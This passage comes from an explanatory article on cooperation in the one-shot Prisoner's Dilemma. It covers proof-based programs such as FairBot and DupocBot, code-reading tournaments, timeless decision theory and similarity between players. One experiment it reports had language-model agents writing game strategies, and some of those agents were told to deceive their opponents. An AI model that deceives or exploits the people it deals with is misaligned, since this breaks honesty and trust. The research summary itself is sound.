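|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
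| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Two FairBots are in equilibrium, and so are two PrudentBots or one of each. Both players get 3 in these pairings, and a player could get 5 only by defecting against a program that cooperates. Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot ever cooperates with a defector, so neither player can gain by switching programs.

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four programs, but no program does best against every possible opponent. For any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, and PrudentBot gets 1. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, and consider PrudentBot good enough for the opponents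 one might expect.

They also proved that PrudentBot needs something like its second test. Suppose a program bases its move only on what it can prove about how the other program treats it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both. To tell them apart, it has to consider how they treat a third program.

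### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above would search forever if there were no proof to find, so a usable version needs a limit on its search. Critch and colleagues analysed DupocBot(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. The limit can change the outcome. For example, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, cooperates with DefectBot when its limit is 10 characters, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

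Critch had earlier proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*. Suppose the proof system can show that, for all *k* above some value, □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*). Then *p*(*k*) is provable for every sufficiently large *k*. If *p*(*k*) is the statement that DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with its own copy, the condition holds, because the program cooperates whenever it finds a proof of that statement within its limit. Two copies of DupocBot(*k*) therefore cooperate once *k* is large enough.

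Few people expect this. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% thought the search would run out and the programs would defect.

DupocBot looks for a proof that the other program cooperates. A variant called CIMCIC looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates", which is closer to the question a UDT player asks. When the limit on proof length is large, two CIMCICs cooperate without either having to go first. CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate with each other.

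Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The programs are mirror images, so one would expect them to make opposite moves, and DupocBot would have to be the one defecting because it never cooperates with a defector. But the proof system might not treat the words "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically. If statements about one have shorter proofs than statements about the other, the limit on proof length could change the outcome.

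Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. The system is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot's search and CupodBot's mirror-image search therefore either both succeed or both fail, and in both cases the bots make opposite moves. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, so it defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This result holds for every length limit, but only for proof systems with this symmetry.

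They also corrected an error in the earlier work. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other defects". Once its proof-search limit is large enough, it defects against everyone, though Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Finding the proof makes DIMCID defect, so "I cooperate" is false, and a conditional with a false premise is true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists whatever the other program does. Proof-searching UDT agents have a similar problem with spurious proofs.

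Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models wrote most of it over about two months. More than half of the lines prove that the proof system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch's theorem had assumed a stronger version of this. The result that DupocBot cooperates with its own copy therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption about the proof system.

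The formalization decides 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search for a short proof has failed. A successful search finds a proof that is itself the evidence of success, but a proof that no short proof exists may be longer than any the search was allowed to consider. The underlying question, which remains open, is whether the system can prove, in about *n* symbols, that none of its proofs of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction.

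PrudentBot depends on that answer too. It has to prove that the other program defects against DefectBot, which for a proof-searching opponent means proving that a search fails. The original PrudentBot could use PA+1 for this, but the bounded version has one proof system and one length limit for both tests. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot if the required proof fits within the limit; otherwise, all of them defect. The results for PrudentBot in the table above are therefore not yet established for programs that anyone could run.

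### Programs written by people and by language models

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which each program received its opponent's source code. The 21 entries were written in Scheme. Each played one round against every other entry and had ten seconds to return a move. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored their opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

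Luck played a large part in those scores. Three entries simply cooperated every time, yet they received 24, 28 and 26 points. One participant reran the whole tournament 100 times and averaged the results:

| Program | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn's | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram's | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy's (original winner) | 39 | 35.0 |
| CooperateBot | 24 | 26.1 |

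Quinn's program defected against everything except the three entries that always cooperated. It also waited nine of its ten seconds before defecting, so that any program that ran it twice would run out of time. The entry by selbram was supposed to copy cooperative opponents after checking that they could reproduce their own code, but it never cooperated in the original tournament. Its designer had expected many more programs of the same kind, which would cooperate with each other.

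Defection did well because so many entries failed to punish it. Most of the programs that cooperated with selbram's would also have cooperated with DefectBot. One entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, and "didn't bother changing it". The prize, half a bitcoin, went only to the top scorer, so entrants had a reason to lower other people's scores as well as raise their own. The tournament is therefore weak evidence against cooperation through proofs. It does show that reading code helps little if most opponents were written in a hurry, and that a designer needs some idea of who else will enter.

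*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models understand code, using 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict from a program's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then ran the programs to find the correct answers. To stop the models from relying on descriptive names, they also prepared versions without comments or the original class names, and versions in which every name was a meaningless string.

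The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the comments and class names were missing, and 84% when all the names were meaningless. Models made more mistakes with programs that involved chance. Predicting how a program treats a constant cooperator is easier than FairBot's task of establishing how the program treats FairBot itself.

In a second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program could read the other's code while it played. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten separate runs. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to use deception where it helped.

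The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten versions. After that, the agents moved towards simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation in which more successful types became more common, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over the population and remain stable.

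Tit-for-tat works because players can retaliate in the next round, which a one-shot game doesn't have. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether language models would cooperate in a single round based on each other's code. None of the programs used formal proofs either. The Lean formalization of 2026 comes closer, because a language-model agent constructed many of its proofs about how one program treats another. But those programs are only a few lines long and are written in a language designed for the purpose.

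### Legible code, sound proofs and enough computation

FairBot can cooperate with a player that doesn't resemble it, but it needs that player's actual code and has no protection against a player who shows one program and runs another. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their model. The code must also be easy to reason about. If the proof that a program would cooperate is longer than DupocBot's limit, DupocBot defects against it. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because designers who write clear code do better against programs such as DupocBot than those whose code is too tangled to analyse.

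The same could apply to organisations. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions whose internal rules commit each to cooperate once it knows that the other will. Each inspects the other's policies, culture and staff, and both sign a document stating that the records show a readiness to cooperate. Nobody can enforce this document as a contract, so if it works, it is because each institution's own rules take effect when it reads the document. Barasz and colleagues, however, do not consider the step from programs to companies or governments straightforward.

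The players must also have enough logic in common. Two FairBots can cooperate while using different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove every theorem of some shared core that is strong enough for the Löb argument. The systems may even contradict each other. For example, the FairBots would still cooperate if one used PA+1 and the other used PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent.

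To cooperate, a player needs a proof system that shares a core with the other player's, and to avoid being exploited, it needs that system to be sound. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if PA contains a contradiction will defect, assuming that PA is consistent. But the system with the false axiom proves that PA contains a contradiction, and so proves that this opponent cooperates. A FairBot that relied on this system would cooperate and get 0.

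Finally, the search takes computing power, because the time needed to check every possible string in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Levine also lists finding an explicit limit above which two bounded FairBots cooperate as an open problem. A designer can shorten the search by putting a likely proof first, since the theorem holds for any search order. Two DupocBots finish in a fraction of a second if the first string they check is the proof of their own cooperation. But a program prepared this way may still be far too slow against opponents its designer didn't foresee.

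A player can avoid these drawbacks by relying on a competent reader instead of proof. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran a tournament in which the strategies were short documents in plain English, and a language model decided what each would do on reading another. One player in each pair chose whether to share a sum equally or keep all of it, and then they swapped roles. The combined payoffs from both roles form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Of the nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those who would share in return, which is FairBot's rule without the proof. The one that never shared came last. Unlike CliqueBot, a language model can recognise the same strategy in different words. But it can also misread a strategy, and a player may then cooperate with a defector, which a FairBot with a sound proof system never does.

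## Facing a player whose code is hidden: the timeless procedure

A player who cannot see the other's code, or any description of it, cannot run that code or prove anything about it. Often the player knows only that somebody else faces the same choice with the same payoffs. TDT also covers this case. A TDT player draws a causal graph of the situation that includes the unknown output of their own decision algorithm, then asks what else depends on that output.

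### Adding a calculation to a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to calculate with such graphs. His method assumes that the graph shows every common cause. If two events don't influence each other, someone who knows all the causes of both learns nothing more about one by observing the other.

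Yudkowsky pointed out that calculations break this rule. Suppose a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has checked every transistor in both, but hasn't worked out the answer and knows only that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. Since the observer knows everything that could physically affect the displays, the displays are independent in an ordinary causal graph. If each answer has a 50% chance, the graph implies a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia will show 669,186 and the one on Neptune will show 669,168.

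The observer might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and $1 for a bet that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. But the observer wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if both happen.

To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but anyone who sees one display can infer the answer, and from that the other display. The node also works for unreliable machines. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), three slightly faulty calculators multiply 123 by 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, and an observer treats all three results as evidence about the true answer.

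The new arrows represent the observer's uncertainty, not a physical effect of numbers on electrons. That uncertainty behaves as it would if the two displays had an ordinary common cause that the observer hadn't seen.

The node represents a computation, which is an algorithm applied to specific inputs. For example, multiplication is an algorithm, and 678 × 987 is a computation with a single answer. Two players who run the same algorithm on different information may therefore be doing different computations, like the numbered copies who had to choose between A and B.

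Two players can differ in ways that don't affect their decision. If one copy of a person sits in a green room and another in a blue room, and neither knows of any reason the colour would matter, they will very probably decide alike. The other player may not need to follow the same steps either. As a schoolboy, Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one, and got 5,050, the same answer a pupil would get by adding them. If each of two outputs implies the other, Yudkowsky treats them as a single node. Whether players who are merely similar can share a node is more controversial.

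### The graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Yudkowsky explains the method with a version of Newcomb's problem in which Andy's mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy, runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fills or empties the closed box accordingly. At 8 a.m. Andy chooses. In the graph, a single node represents the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's own.

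For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a second player takes the place of the copy. The graph then has these arrows:

- from the output of the decision algorithm, given this game and these payoffs, to player 1's act and to player 2's act
- from each player's makeup, meaning their brain or machine and whatever shaped it, to that player's own act
- from both acts to each player's payoff

There is no arrow between the two acts, because neither player can influence the other. Player 1 then proceeds as follows:

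1. Draw the ordinary causal graph, with the players' makeup, their acts and their payoffs.
2. Add a node for the output of the decision algorithm, which player 1 does not yet know.
3. Draw an arrow from this node to every place where the algorithm runs, including the other player.
4. Fill in everything already known, such as the players' makeup.
5. Set the node to "cooperate" and work out the expected payoff. Then do the same for "defect".
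6. Return the output with the higher expected payoff.

If both players run the same computation, the node for its output determines both acts. Player 1 therefore compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Player 2 reasons the same way and also cooperates, although neither has seen the other's code.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* states the rule as a formula. Let *U*(*o*) be the utility of outcome *o*, and let *P*(*o*; *a*) be the probability that *o* would follow if this computation returned *a*, given everything else the player knows. The player returns the *a* that maximizes the sum of *U*(*o*) × *P*(*o*; *a*) over all outcomes.

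"This computation" refers to the computation that is evaluating the formula. A program can refer to itself in this way, much as the sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem refers to its own provability. The player assumes one output and traces the consequences, then does the same for the other, so it doesn't have to run the whole procedure again inside itself to find out what it will do.

The arrows also determine which similarities between the players are relevant. Suppose the two players grew up in the same household, and people from that household usually cooperate. For an EDT player, cooperating could be evidence of having absorbed the household's values, and so evidence that the other player will cooperate too. A TDT player who sets the output node doesn't revise any beliefs about the upbringing, because no arrow leads from the output back to it. The upbringing therefore has the same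 effect on the other player's predicted act whether the TDT player is evaluating cooperation or defection. The gene in the gum-chewing case is irrelevant for the same reason. The household matters only if it taught both players to decide by the same reasoning.

### Where each theory makes its cut

To work out what would happen if a node had a certain value, one deletes the arrows leading into it, sets the value, and follows the arrows leading out. Decision theorists call this surgery on the graph, and CDT and TDT perform it at different nodes.

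A CDT player intervenes on their own act. This removes the arrow from the decision algorithm to that act but leaves the arrow from the algorithm to the other player's act. The other player's probability *x* of cooperating therefore stays the same, and defecting is again worth 1 + *x* more than cooperating. A TDT player intervenes one step further back, on the output node, so both acts change together.

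Yudkowsky argues that players who use causal decision theory (CDT) make an unjustified exception of themselves. In his example, Bob, a CDT player, watches a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem. Whenever someone takes only the closed box, Bob correctly expects it to contain the million. On his own turn, he deletes the arrow in his causal graph that made those forecasts accurate and treats the contents of the box as unrelated to his choice. Yudkowsky asks, "Why does Bob think he is a special case?" Bob could make the same exception after watching a thousand pairs of twins play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

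The exception can also cost money. Suppose the closed box was full in 63 of the last 100 rounds, and Bob concludes that the million has a 63% chance of being there whatever he does. A third option lets him take both boxes and pay $100 for a side bet that returns $500 if the closed box is full. He values the bet at $315, so he accepts. But the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left the closed one empty, so Bob loses his $100.

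A CDT player who knows in advance that they will take both boxes also knows that the closed box is empty, and declines the bet. The example therefore works only against players who don't foresee their own decision. But even if a player does foresee it and then decides to try the other option, they have to change their forecast for both options. TDT players don't have this problem, because if they try the other option once out of curiosity, they get what their graph predicted for it.

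Yudkowsky's complaint that CDT players imagine a world they could know to be impossible applies in part to TDT players too. A deterministic algorithm has only one output for a given input, so when a player considers two outputs, one cannot occur. Yudkowsky accepts this but says the player doesn't yet know which one is impossible. The complaint is a good argument against a CDT player who knows that the other player is a copy, but a weaker one against a player facing a stranger, who may be running a different computation.

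### How much dependence is enough

In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky explained that a player should cooperate only if their algorithm's returning "cooperate" makes it sufficiently more likely that the other player's algorithm returns it too. How much more likely it must be depends on the payoffs. Each algorithm's output also depends on what its player knows and believes. Yudkowsky was correcting some participants who had taken TDT to be a narrower rule for cooperating with other TDT players.

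As before, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting 1 + 4*q*, where *p* and *q* are now the chances that the other player cooperates if the player's own algorithm returns "cooperate" and if it returns "defect". A TDT player therefore cooperates when

3*p* > 1 + 4*q*.

An EDT player uses the same inequality, but a TDT player gets *p* and *q* from surgery on the output node.

The inequality can also be written as *p* − *q* > (1 + *q*)/3. The gap between *p* and *q* must exceed a third when *q* is 0, and the threshold rises with *q*. Once *q* reaches one half, even a *p* of 1 is not enough. A player who expects the other to cooperate at least half the time even against a defector should therefore defect, because defecting will bring the payoff of 5 too often for cooperating to do better.

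Now let *m* be the chance that the other player's act follows the output of the player's own algorithm. The threshold for *m* depends on what the other player does the rest of the time:

| If the other's act doesn't follow the algorithm, the other | *p* | *q* | Cooperate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | *m* | 1 − *m* | *m* > 5/7 |
| always cooperates | 1 | 1 − *m* | *m* > 1/2 |
| always defects | *m* | 0 | *m* > 1/3 |

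The first row describes a player who runs the same algorithm but sometimes slips and does the opposite of what it returns. The threshold is 5/7, the same as the EDT player's. Slips weaken the case for cooperating because they also happen when the algorithm returns "defect", and a defector whose opponent slips and cooperates gets 5.

The last row describes a population in which some players share the algorithm and all the others defect. A player who defects never gets 5, so the inequality is 3*m* > 1. Wei Dai gave a similar example in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, with a payoff of 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for defecting against a cooperator. A TDT player has an even chance of meeting another TDT player or a CDT player. Cooperating is worth 2.5 on average and defecting is worth 1, so the TDT player cooperates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating would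 be worth 1.5, which is still more than 1. Any CDT player in the population does better than the cooperators, but the TDT player should still cooperate at these odds.

If nothing about the other player depends on the algorithm, *m* is 0 and *p* equals *q*. The inequality then becomes 3*p* > 1 + 4*p*, which is never true. A TDT player, like a UDT player, therefore defects even against someone who is certain to cooperate regardless.

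The right choice therefore depends on the alternative as well as on *m*. If *m* is 40%, a TDT player should cooperate when the alternative is a committed defector, but defect when it is a committed cooperator or a slip.

How far *p* must exceed *q* also depends on the payoffs. For the two psychological twins, who each have a million dollars at stake, a difference of only 0.001 is needed. Yudkowsky says that CDT gives a quantitatively wrong answer even if the dependence is as small as 0.0001. Such an error can matter when someone is choosing an amount, such as how much money to put into each of several projects. A dependence of 0.0001 would not change a choice between cooperating and defecting, even for the twins.

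Two TDT players may also defect against each other. If one wrongly believes that the other's choice is unrelated to their own, that player defects. The two share an algorithm but hold different beliefs, so they are no longer doing the same computation. To cooperate, each player has to think the other is likely enough to be similar, and likely enough to think the same of them.

### Dependence without reading code

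The rule is of little use with a hidden player unless one can estimate *p* and *q*. Dai doubted that players could count on any dependence if neither could prove what code it ran. In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he argued that knowing only that both sides had arrived at the same decision theory would not be enough, because the AIs' designers would choose independently and build in defection.

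Yudkowsky answered that Dai was already relying on a dependence between the players. Dai had used a single line of reasoning to predict what all of them would do. If that prediction was any good, their choices had to result from similar reasoning, so they were physically but not logically independent. In Yudkowsky's view, anyone who argues that nearly everyone will defect is already guessing what other players' code returns, whereas Dai seemed to think of modelling another player as a formal exercise that required closely inspecting source code.

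He illustrated this with encounters between species from different planets, which play a single Prisoner's Dilemma when they meet. Dai would expect cooperation in the fourth encounter if both sides had cooperated in each of the first three, and Yudkowsky would expect more defection if both sides had defected in all three. The species have no common history that could explain the pattern, so Yudkowsky concluded that the expectation must come from the idea that different species end up reasoning in similar ways.

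Another participant went further, saying that merely knowing the other player exists creates some logical dependence, though how to use such a "minuscule amount" was a separate question.

The argument shows that players can have evidence of dependence without reading code, but not that there is enough dependence to justify cooperating. Three mutual defections might also mean that evolution gives most species an urge to defect, without any reasoning about twins or shared algorithms. In the graph, that urge would belong to the players' makeup. One could then predict the next defection with confidence even though *p* and *q* would be equal.

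Dai's later comments develop a similar objection. He thought evolution was unlikely to produce minds that follow TDT. In some species, everyone might find the case for TDT obvious, while in others everyone might find the case for defecting obvious. Only in the remaining species would some individuals settle the question by explicit argument, as Dai and Yudkowsky were trying to do. Dai and Yudkowsky's decision would be correlated mainly with those individuals' decisions. If there were few such individuals, cooperating would hardly make anyone else more likely to cooperate. Dai added that intuitions also come from mental computations, perhaps similar ones, so the correlation might extend somewhat further.

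Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that if most players cooperate or defect for various unrelated reasons, the rare TDT players will correctly defect. He and Dai therefore agreed that the answer depends on how many other players reason the same way, but they disagreed about the number, and neither had any data on it.

In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considered groups of different sizes. If a random opponent has a chance *g* of belonging to the player's own group of like-minded reasoners, and everyone else's choice is unrelated, then *p* − *q* equals *g*. A large group loses more by defecting than a small one does, because its defection makes its members' opponents much more likely to defect.

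A player might therefore want to belong to a smaller group, perhaps by basing its decision on some random quirk. But everyone else in the group has the same reason to break away, so they share that decision too. If the players in every small group conclude that they can safely defect because their group is small, they are all following the same reasoning and together form a large group. Yudkowsky described his understanding of these questions as "still shaky".

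### When the other's choice depends on how one chooses

TDT, as Yudkowsky described it in 2009, works when the other player's choice depends only on the choice the TDT player makes. Newcomb's predictor and a twin both respond this way, so the TDT player can set the output node and work out the result.

Some opponents respond to more than the player's choice. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with players who cooperate only in return, but defects against players who would cooperate with anyone. Two players who both choose to cooperate can therefore get different treatment from PrudentBot, depending on what would have made them defect. Asking what happens if the algorithm returns "cooperate" isn't enough to determine how such an opponent will respond.

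If both players reason like this, each one's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on theirs, so neither choice can be worked out first. An ordinary causal graph can't represent this because its arrows may not form a circle. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to resolve the regress except in a symmetrical situation, where the players can predict that they will do the same thing, so a single node represents both.

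That exception covers the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, but not every game between TDT players, because a TDT player also responds to how the other player's choice depends on its own. If the players' payoffs or information differ, there may be no single node that represents both. PrudentBot uses Löb's theorem to avoid the regress, but it needs the other player's code.

Without symmetry, it can matter which player treats the other's decision as given. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other no sensible choice except to swerve. Algorithms that never communicate can face a similar problem, because each does better if its own decision is the one treated as given.

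Dai suggested that the order depends on who can simulate whom. If Alice can simulate Bob but Bob can't simulate Alice, then Bob in effect decides first, because Alice has to take his decision as given. Yudkowsky objected that Alice would then often be worse off for having more computing power, even though a rational player could always choose to use less of it. Other participants pointed out that deciding second isn't always a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the player who knows the other's move wins. Yudkowsky left open who decides first.

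Drawing the graph is also a problem. Philosophers' puzzles supply it by stipulating that the other player is a copy or that the predictor is reliable. Someone facing a real stranger has to decide whether to draw an arrow from their own algorithm to the stranger's act, and how strong the connection is. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the theory is incomplete for some cases, including computations that are only uncertainly correlated.

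The 2010 paper has a provisional method for one such case, where the predictor only approximates Andy's reasoning. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to the arrow. The arrow points that way because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but not vice versa. Yudkowsky admits that this method is somewhat ad hoc. It is also hard to apply to two strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither is a model of the other.

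## Checking that the other player is similar in the way the argument needs

Two players can be similar in many ways that don't matter in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument for cooperating works only if the other player would make the same choice as this player, whether that is to cooperate or to defect. If two players cooperate for unrelated reasons, their choices match, but either could have defected and received a payoff of 5, because the other would still have cooperated.

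### Four kinds of similarity

| The players share | The other's choice | In the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Identical code and the same input | Matches, whatever this player chooses | UDT, TDT and EDT players cooperate; CDT players defect |
| Equivalent algorithms and the same input | Matches, whatever this player chooses | The same, if the players know of the equivalence |
| Only the same output on this input | Matches the actual choice, but perhaps not the alternative | Cooperating makes sense only if the match would hold either way |
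| Only a correlation | Becomes more or less likely to match | EDT players cooperate if the correlation is strong enough; TDT players also need it to come from shared reasoning |

The argument requires the two players to agree on this problem, not on every input. Two imperfect copies might be certain to agree on it even if they disagree about many other problems.

Two players can give the same output on this input by coincidence. Suppose Bob always cooperates, and Alice cooperates because she thinks he reasons as she does. Their moves match, but Bob would also have cooperated if she had defected, so her mistake leaves her with 2 less than she could have had. Someone who saw only the two moves couldn't tell this pair from a pair of twins. A long record of matching moves has the same weakness if neither player's move ever varied.

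Correlation comes in degrees, but it is hard to say what the degrees measure. One participant in an online discussion wanted a smooth scale, on which two algorithms that differ only in some very unlikely case would cooperate almost as readily as copies. Another replied that two fully specified algorithms in fully specified situations are either logically identical or not. On that view, the degrees come from a player's uncertainty about the other's algorithm and situation. The same participant worried that, on this definition, humans might never correlate with anything.

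### Information, common knowledge and symmetry

Even identical players need the same relevant information to cooperate. Suppose someone tells Alice that Bob is her copy but tells Bob nothing. Bob thinks Alice is a stranger, so he defects. Alice can predict this, so she defects too, even though what she heard was true.

Like Hofstadter's superrational players, they also need common knowledge of their similarity, meaning that each knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The mathematician Bob Wolf devised a game that shows how easily this can fail. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing.

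Hofstadter would not push, and Wolf would. A player who suspects that one of the others might waver begins to waver too, then realises that everyone else is probably thinking the same. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt", and thought clever players would succumb to it faster than slow ones. If each of the other nineteen holds back independently with probability *z*, holding back is worth $1,000 × *z*¹⁹ on average, which exceeds the $100 for pushing only if *z* is above about 89%.

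The Prisoner's Dilemma is even harder, because a player has a reason to defect even when certain that the other will cooperate. Two copies with the same evidence at least avoid the regress, because any doubt that leads one to defect also leads the other to defect.

The game must also look the same from each player's position, even though each wants a high payoff for itself. A LessWrong discussion of a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma suggests testing this by swapping two players' positions, along with their places in the utility functions, and checking that the game is unchanged. In that game, a player who defects gets two offspring, and a player who cooperates gives three to each of the others. Each player cares only about its own offspring, so their utility functions differ, but the game still passes the test. Each player can then expect another with the same algorithm to make the same choice.

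For two players, the condition is that

*u*₁(*a*, *b*) = *u*₂(*b*, *a*)

for every pair of moves, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' payoffs and player 1's move comes first in each pair. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 satisfy it. If player 2 got 7 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, both would still face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the condition would fail. Humanity and a machine that values only paperclips could satisfy it, provided that the stakes were such that each valued its own four outcomes in the same proportions as the other.

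Players who fail the test might still make the same choice. For example, both might reason that the difference between 5 and 7 is irrelevant. But they would need an argument for that, and couldn't rely on symmetry alone.

### From the same theory to the same choice

Hofstadter's 1983 letter game tested whether similar people in the same position choose alike. Fourteen of the twenty friends defected and six cooperated. David Policansky defected because defecting pays more than cooperating whatever the others do. Robert Axelrod, known for showing that cooperative strategies do well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Dorothy Denning defected and her husband Peter cooperated, the reverse of what Hofstadter had predicted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be swindled than swindle someone else.

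Scott Buresh came closest to the argument Hofstadter had in mind. He assumed everyone else was going through the same mental process as he was. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he expected six or seven of the twenty to cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that he would make about three times as much by defecting, so he defected.

Hofstadter's friends were alike enough to be predictable as a group. The first seven replies he describes split five to two for defection, the same proportion as the final result. But a predictable split doesn't mean that one friend's choice will match another's. A player who already knows that about a third of the others will cooperate learns little more about the others by making their own decision.

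A better approach would have been to estimate how many of the twenty were reasoning in the same way, and to choose for that group alone. Let *k* be the size of the group, including the player, and let *c* be the number of outsiders who will cooperate anyway. The remaining outsiders defect. If the group cooperates, each member gets 3(*k* − 1) + 3*c* dollars. If it defects, each gets 19 + 4*c*. Cooperating is therefore better only if

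3*k* > 22 + *c*.

If all the outsiders defect, the group needs at least eight members. If six outsiders cooperate for reasons of their own, it needs ten. Nothing in the replies suggests that a group of that size existed or that anyone was choosing on behalf of one.

Hofstadter's friends had no agreed theory of decision, so one might expect players who share a theory to do better. But players with the same theory can still choose differently if only one of them believes that their choices depend on each other. A proposal on LessWrong therefore lists several things that a player must consider sufficiently likely before cooperating:

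- The players' decision theories are compatible, in that both allow a player to take the dependence into account.
- Their methods of forming beliefs give similar results from similar evidence, and neither player can change its method alone.
- They have seen compatible evidence.
- It is rational to cooperate on the basis of such a dependence at all.

How likely the conditions must be to justify cooperating depends on the payoffs. The first three conditions concern the other player, and small doubts about them add up. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 51%. At 90% each, it is 73%. If the other player defects whenever a condition fails, 51% is enough, but if a failure makes them do the opposite of what you do, 73% is barely enough.

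Compatibility matters because the choices of a CDT player and an EDT player cannot depend on each other in this game. If someone told both players that their choices were certain to match, the EDT player would cooperate and the CDT player would still defect, so the claim would be false.

One reader objected to the conditions about forming beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob form beliefs in completely different ways and from completely different evidence, but happen to arrive at the same beliefs, including the belief that they share both their beliefs and their decision algorithm. The reader argued that Alice and Bob should cooperate, and that how they came to those beliefs is irrelevant.

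The proposal's author answered that two players don't make their choices depend on each other just by believing that they do. If Bob always cooperates, he will cooperate whatever Alice does, even if she is convinced that their choices depend on each other. They would be "two suckers cooperating for wrong reasons", and either could have taken advantage of the other.

The answer is correct, but it doesn't refute the reader's example. Alice and Bob apply the same algorithm to the same beliefs in that example, so their belief in the dependence is true. A player who always cooperates isn't running that algorithm. The history of the beliefs matters for another reason, which the reader partly conceded. If Alice reconsiders and abandons her belief, she will defect, but Bob, whose beliefs have a different source, may not defect. The players therefore need to be similar in how they would reconsider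 their beliefs, as well as in what they believe.

### When each player runs only an approximation

So far, the players have run their decision algorithms exactly. Real players have limited time and computing power, so two players who both want to follow functional decision theory might approximate it with different algorithms. One might sample a few thousand possible outcomes, while the other uses a rule of thumb.

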